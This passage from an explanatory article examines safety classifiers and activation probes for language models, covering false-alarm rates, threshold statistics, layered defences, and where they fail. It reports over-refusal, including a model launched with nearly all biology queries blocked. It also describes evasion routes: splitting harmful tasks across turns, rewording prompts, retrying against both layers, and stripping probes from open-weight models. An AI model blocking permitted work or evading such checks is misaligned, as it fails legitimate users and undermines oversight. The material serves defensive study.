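Even a perfect catch rate would add only 50 correct alarms. This is why Kramár and colleagues, when choosing their thresholds, gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. They gave a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half the weight of a missed attack, because such questions are much less common.

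A second stage can remove most of the false alarms. If another classifier checks the 50,950 flagged prompts, again catches 95% of the harmful ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 900 correct alarms and 500 false ones remain. This assumes that the second classifier doesn't tend to wrongly flag the same harmless prompts as the first.

Repeated checks make the problem worse. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 40% over ten independent checks:

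1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Developers therefore need to measure false alarms per conversation or task, not just per message. A probe can also perform well on average and still be useless as an alarm. In one of Gao's tests, a probe scored harmful attempts higher than harmless ones about 92% of the time. But with ten attempts at each task and a threshold set to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks, it detected none of the 38 tasks that included a harmful attempt.

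Choosing a threshold for very rare false alarms takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than α, a developer needs at least

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

independent harmless examples. For a rate of 5%, n is 59, as Gao notes. For 0.05%, the same formula gives almost 6,000. These are minimums, and with so few examples the threshold has to be at least as high as the highest harmless score, which may let many harmful prompts through.

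### When the intent is unclear

Security and biology questions are hard to classify because defenders and attackers often need the same facts. Kramár and colleagues tested classifiers on harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of them, while the chosen probe and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged 6.7%. All three flagged less than 1% of ordinary short prompts.

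Context can also make a destructive request look routine. In one of Alfano and colleagues' artificial sessions, a user presented permanently destroying billing records as part of closing an account. The probe flagged the request, but Kimi K3 did not. A legitimate administrator might send almost the same message, so no classifier could be certain from the text alone.

The test scores, including the 93.1%, partly avoid this difficulty because they leave out the most ambiguous passages. Alfano and colleagues had a language model label each passage through a series of policy questions. When the possible answers led to different verdicts, the researchers left the passage unlabelled and excluded it from both training and testing.

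Companies can decide in advance whether they would rather block harmless requests or miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's classifiers block what it calls a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It widened this margin for Claude Fable 5 compared with earlier models. It also launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate researchers. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, so users whose harmless requests were blocked usually got a worse answer rather than none.

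A single over-refusal rate is hard to interpret because it depends on which harmless prompts are tested. The classifiers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, while those for Claude Opus 5 blocked 17.4% of one set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. These rates are not directly comparable, since the models, filters and prompts all differ. A system that almost never refuses most users may still refuse a pharmacologist every day.

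### Harm spread over several messages

A person can also divide a harmful task into requests that each look innocent, so a classifier that judges one message at a time has nothing to flag. Giving the classifier the earlier conversation helps but does not solve the problem. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose missed 8.6% of short attacks and 26% of conversations that became malicious over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed 8.6% of the short attacks, but only 13.5% of the longer conversations.

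If the requests come in separate conversations, the company has to look for patterns in a user's activity over time. Bengio and colleagues note that this lets developers cut off malicious users, but that enforcement can also hinder useful safety research and some kinds of misuse remain hard to detect. This monitoring usually happens after the model has answered, so it does more to limit further harm than to prevent the first answer.

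### Languages other than English

Bengio and colleagues cite research in which chatbots were more likely to behave harmfully in languages that are rare in their training data. Many of these languages are spoken mainly in the Global South. A filter built from a language model may have the same weakness, in which case the filter and the chatbot would fail on the same prompts.

Developers can try to prevent this by training on several languages. Sharma and colleagues translated some of their artificial examples, and Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and dialects. But a classifier may still be less accurate in some of the languages it covers, and translated English examples may miss local slang and insults. It is also hard to say how serious the weakness is, because Nguyen and colleagues found that the measured success of attacks in such languages depends heavily on how researchers judge the answers.

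### What a filter adds to a model that already refuses

Many companies use a filter together with a model trained to refuse harmful requests. If each layer misses 10% of harmful prompts, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss 1%. The correct formula is

p(both miss) = p(model misses) × p(filter misses | model misses)

The second factor is 10% only if the two layers fail independently. If the filter misses half of the prompts that get past the model, the combined rate is 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%. If both layers fail on exactly the same prompts, the combined rate is 10% and the filter adds no protection.

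Sharma and colleagues measured each layer's contribution on a sample of prompts from their attack competition:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that had passed the other two layers, so the layers didn't all fail on the same prompts. The small effect of safety training is harder to interpret. Even without it, only 16% of attacks succeeded, probably because many participants had reworded their questions until little of the harmful meaning remained.

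Alfano and colleagues' results come closer to a test of whether the two layers fail independently. They replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam, and the probe reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. It therefore missed about 7% of the attacks that had succeeded against the model, similar to the 6% of harmful sessions that it missed in the main test. Miss rates would be similar if the layers failed independently. But the two tests contained different attacks, and the attacker had never tried to get past the probe. The probe also missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks.

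Layers that work differently are more likely to fail on different prompts. In the 2026 study, Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that their classifiers gave to about 7,000 jailbreak attempts. Scores from the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than scores from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

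A probe might help even after harmless fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, since Cao and colleagues could still detect harmful requests from the internal activity of such models. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own data could therefore still have a working probe even if the chatbot refuses fewer harmful requests, though it would need to test the probe on each new version.

Whether the two layers fail independently also depends on who writes the prompts. An attacker who can keep trying will discard every prompt that either layer stops and be left with the few that get past both, even if such prompts are rare among ordinary harmful requests.

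### When users run the model themselves

All these checks depend on whoever operates the model. Reflection provides instructions for adding Alfano and colleagues' probe to two widely used programs for running language models, so a company that hosts Beam can protect its service cheaply. But anyone who downloads Beam can run it without the probe, and Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious users of open-weight models can remove other safeguard code too. Operators can leave out conditional activation steering just as easily, because it is a step they add while the model runs.
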